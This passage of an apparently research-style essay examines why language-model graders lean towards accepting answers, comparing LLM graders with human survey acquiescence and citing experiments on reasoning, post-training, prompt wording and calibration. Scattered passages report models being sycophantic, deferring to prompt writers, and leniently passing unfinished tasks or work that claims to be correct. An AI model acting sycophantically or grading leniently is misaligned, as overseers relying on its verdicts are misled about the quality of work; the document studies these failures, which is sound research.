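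| Confirming search | Looks for cases that fit the statement | It misses omissions more often than plain errors |

### Saving effort

In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick proposed that people often satisfice, meaning they settle for an acceptable answer when finding the best one would take a lot of thought. They may search their memory only briefly, or not at all, and then agree with whatever statement they are given. They may also choose the first option that seems reasonable. According to *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions*, satisficing depends on how able and motivated respondents are and how hard the question is.

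The most direct evidence comes from experiments that increase the mental load on respondents. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, found only two such studies, and acquiescence rose with load in both. They also report more acquiescence in telephone surveys than in face-to-face, paper or online ones, perhaps because people on the phone have to remember the question and the options. Motivation has less support as a cause, since paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias in Hill and Roberts' political surveys.

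A language model may not save any effort by answering "yes". A model that answers without reasoning does about the same amount of computation for "yes" as for "no", and it doesn't get bored. A model that reasons first could stop as soon as it finds something in favor of "yes", and training that rewards short reasoning might teach it to do so. This is conjecture, but we can test whether more reasoning makes graders less lenient.

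Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran ten models at low and medium reasoning effort. Between the two settings, accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points and leniency (the share of errors that were wrong acceptances) differed by 2.3 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. The level of detail in the prompt changed leniency by 18.1 points on average, and the choice of model changed it by 23.2. On the 47 answers that divided the graders most, changing the effort setting reversed 13.5% of the verdicts but changed leniency by only 0.8 points, so the reversals toward acceptance and toward rejection must have nearly cancelled out.

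This is evidence against the effort explanation, but the test was easy because the graders had the correct answer, and comparing another answer with it takes little reasoning. Also, none of the models ran without reasoning.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off, asking them which of two responses was better. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, by about 10 points overall and from 60% to 79% on difficult conversations. The smallest model stayed below 50% on those conversations with or without reasoning. On safety questions, giving the largest model a rubric improved its accuracy more than letting it reason did (95% compared with 88%).

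With reasoning, the largest model also chose the same response more often after the two responses swapped places (91% of the time, compared with 83% without reasoning). That fits the effort explanation, because picking the first acceptable option is a form of satisficing. But a grader that has to choose between two responses can't accept both, so the study shows better discrimination but doesn't measure readiness to say yes.

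Huang's moral dilemmas provide better support. Reasoning roughly halved GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to accept whatever the question proposed, although some of this tendency remained in other models.

Satisficing should also increase with difficulty. We can check this roughly with the computer-use runs that Sun and colleagues collected, by calculating decision thresholds for six graders on all the runs and on the hard ones. The three lenient graders became more lenient on the hard runs (GPT-4o's threshold fell from −0.7 to −1.1, for example). Two balanced graders stayed close to zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was slightly strict, became slightly stricter. Difficulty therefore seems to have strengthened any bias a grader already had, whereas satisficing predicts a shift towards "yes". Six graders are too few to be sure, and the hard runs included many failures that looked like successes.

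### Deference

People may also say yes out of politeness or respect for the person asking. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues studied interviews that survey designers use to test draft questions. Respondents in these interviews may report problems they never had because the interviewer keeps asking about them.

Deference can't be the whole explanation, because people also acquiesce in online surveys, where there is no interviewer. People also acquiesce less face to face than on the telephone, whereas we would expect at least as much acquiescence face to face if deference were the main cause.

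An LLM grader could defer to whoever wrote the criterion, which would look like acquiescence, or to the author of the work, which would make it lenient. It could also defer to the person who requested the grading, which could make it lenient or strict depending on what that person seems to want.

The main reason to expect deference from language models is how developers train them. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes sycophancy to models learning that agreeing with a user's stated preferences earns reward. If the same learning also causes yea-saying, post-trained models should say yes more often than base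 models.

Tjuatja and colleagues found that rewording a question to invite agreement affected the base Llama 2 models more than the versions trained with RLHF. The RLHF versions were more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, such as typos.

However, post-training can increase other human-like biases. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested models for the certainty effect, an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes. Three base models scored between 0.00 and 0.09, and the fine-tuned models scored between 0.17 and 0.67. The bias increased even in some models trained only on examples of following instructions, so the increase didn't require training on human approval.

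Laubrock also compared published checkpoints from each stage of post-training for three of the model families. Most of the change in how well the models judged whether a text was AI-written came when they learned to imitate example answers, and the later, preference-based stages usually added little. This result concerns discrimination, so a preference-based stage could still shift the threshold.

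Research suggests that reasoning is only a partial defense against sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding*, reasoning models gave in to pressure about as much as other models. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that reason about images and found no consistent relationship between the length of their reasoning and how often they gave sycophantic answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning helped most when a model's original answer was correct. Models gave in more often when that answer was wrong, possibly because they were less confident. A grader that is unsure of its verdict may therefore be easier to sway, but this is conjecture.

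In sycophancy experiments, the pressure to agree usually comes from a user who has an opinion. Most grading prompts contain no such user, but the work can claim to be correct, and such claims make graders more favorable. Still, most of the models that graded student essays were harsher than people. The models had all gone through post-training, so post-training can't have made them generous to authors in general.

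### Accepting before doubting

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed in 1991 that people automatically accept a statement when they understand it. In his theory, rejecting the statement is a separate step that takes more effort, so distracted people say yes too often. The theory also predicts that rejecting a statement takes longer than accepting it.

Knowles and Condon tested both predictions in 1999 by asking people whether traits from 50 pairs of opposites, such as extroverted and introverted, described them. Under a higher mental load, people chose "It's me" more often. They also took longer to choose "It's not me".

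In *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence*, Hu, Suitner and Navarrete ran three similar experiments with 413 native Italian speakers. Some answered in Italian and others in English, which should require more effort. In the first experiment, the language made no significant difference to how often people said "It's me" of a trait. In the other two, which excluded English words that participants didn't know, the odds of "It's me" were about 17% higher in English. People took longer to reject a trait than to accept it in all three experiments, especially in English.

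The rejections may have been slower simply because the button for rejecting a trait contained the word "not". The effect of language may also depend on the format of the question. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite studies in which people acquiesced less and chose the midpoint more often when they answered rating scales in a second language. A yes/no question has no midpoint, which could explain the difference.

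Language models show a similar tendency, called truth-bias, to believe that statements are honest. *Agentic Scaffolding* cites truth-bias rates of 67–99% in early models. In a later comparison, truth-bias averaged 71.0% for models without reasoning and 59.3% for reasoning models, although the gap was inconsistent. The lower average for reasoning models fits Gilbert's theory if models doubt statements while they reason.

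Laubrock's work on negated statements is harder to reconcile with the theory. The models had to label statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false, and half were true. Two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered "False" almost every time, whereas a model that accepts whatever it understands should have erred towards "True". Their internal activations contained the necessary information, because a simple classifier could use them to separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The word "not" may have biased the models towards "False", so the result doesn't rule out a tendency to accept affirmative statements.

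The biases towards "yes" or "no" that Hasan and colleagues found also occur in current reasoning models, but calibration can often remove them. One calibration method gives the model an input without content and measures which answer it is more likely to give. This resembles the experiment in which people had to guess the answer to a question that nobody had asked. Gilbert's theory can't explain a grader's bias towards "yes" if it occurs even without a statement to evaluate.

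### Searching for confirming evidence

This is the confirmation bias that Weijters and colleagues separated from acquiescence. They cite research suggesting that recalling memories that fit a question may also suppress conflicting ones. They point out that this bias could explain some results usually attributed to acquiescence. In many experiments, each person sees either a statement or its reversal, and people may sincerely remember evidence for whichever version they get. Confirmation bias could therefore account for part of the average human shift of about 10 percentage points.

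This explanation fits the errors of LLM graders best of the four. It predicts that graders will miss omissions more often than plain errors, as Fox and colleagues found in clinical notes. It also fits graders' acceptance of many unfinished computer tasks, and Zhu's case of a grader that credited an answer with mentioning an expansion valve when the answer never did. In each case, the grader could find related material that seemed to support a "yes".

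When Fox and colleagues told a grader to check notes for completeness, it flagged many flawless ones. Confirming search might also explain this result, because a grader that looks for omissions may find things that resemble them even in a complete note.

But graders could miss omissions without any bias in how they search, because omissions are harder to notice than false statements. The Arabic rubrics are also a problem for the theory, because graders often missed the errors that the negative criteria described. A search for evidence that fits the criterion should have found them.

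A better test would be to tell a grader to look for evidence that a criterion is unmet before looking for evidence that it is met. If searching for confirming evidence causes the leniency, the grader should then reject more unmet criteria without rejecting many more met ones. If it rejects many more of both, the instruction has only raised its threshold for counting a criterion as met.

### How much the prompt matters

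These explanations are mainly about the respondent, but a model's readiness to give a particular answer also depends heavily on the prompt, as Laubrock found with judgments of whether texts were AI-written. The size of the effect differs between base and post-trained models. The table shows the average change in threshold and discrimination, ignoring its direction:

| Change to the prompt | Threshold, base models | Threshold, post-trained models | Threshold, all models | Discrimination (d'), all models |
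|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answer options | 1.26 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Add a sentence saying that half the texts are by AI | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Change the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% | 1.08 | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.14 |

Swapping the options gives a model no new information about the text, but it can change many verdicts. Suppose a grader accepts 84% of met criteria and 16% of unmet ones. Lowering its threshold by 0.78, the average shift, would raise those rates to 96% and 41%. Laubrock studied a different task, so we don't know whether the order of the options affects rubric grading as much.

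The order of the options mattered much less after post-training, but this may be partly an artifact, because in 56% of the conditions a model gave the same answer to at least 98% of the texts, so its threshold could hardly move. In the 14 comparisons of stated shares without this problem, the threshold always moved reliably, but discrimination changed reliably in only three.

A grader's threshold for answering "yes" depends on both the model and the prompt, so its lean towards "yes" is less like a personality trait than the human comparison suggests. Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat a sentence about the share of AI texts as a hint about the expected answer, which would be a kind of deference to whoever wrote the prompt. Such deference could also help explain why detailed instructions often make graders stricter, although ordinary instruction-following would explain that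 too.

Another of Laubrock's experiments suggests a cause that none of the four explanations covers. Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether news texts came from a human or an AI. The model's d' on other newspaper texts rose to about 2.2, compared with roughly zero for a version trained without these judgments. On chat messages, d' fell to −0.6, because the features that mark AI writing in news mislead the model in chats.

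Graders might likewise learn a standard for good work from one kind of text and misapply it to another. This could explain why the same model is lenient on one task and harsh on another, but the idea is still a conjecture.

### One grader instead of a population

Human acquiescence is a trait that varies from person to person, and much of the research on it is about why. A deployed grader is a single system, so even if it said yes for the same reasons people do, explanations based on differences in education or income would have no direct equivalent.

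In a survey of 1,000 people, the biases of yeasayers and naysayers partly cancel out. A language model that gives 1,000 verdicts is more like one person answering 1,000 questions. If it leans towards "yes", collecting more verdicts makes the estimate of its pass rate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

A single system is also much easier to experiment on. Researchers can repeat or reword a question without the grader's earlier answers affecting the new one, and with open models they can change the internal computation. Laubrock copied internal states from the post-trained version of Apertus into the base model, at the positions after the negated statement. The base model's d' rose from −0.87 to 4.15, the highest value the test could measure. Researchers cannot run a comparable experiment on people to test Gilbert's theory.

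But a developer can also replace a grader overnight, and the new version may be much harsher or more lenient. Even a well-tested explanation of one grader's leniency may not apply to its successor.
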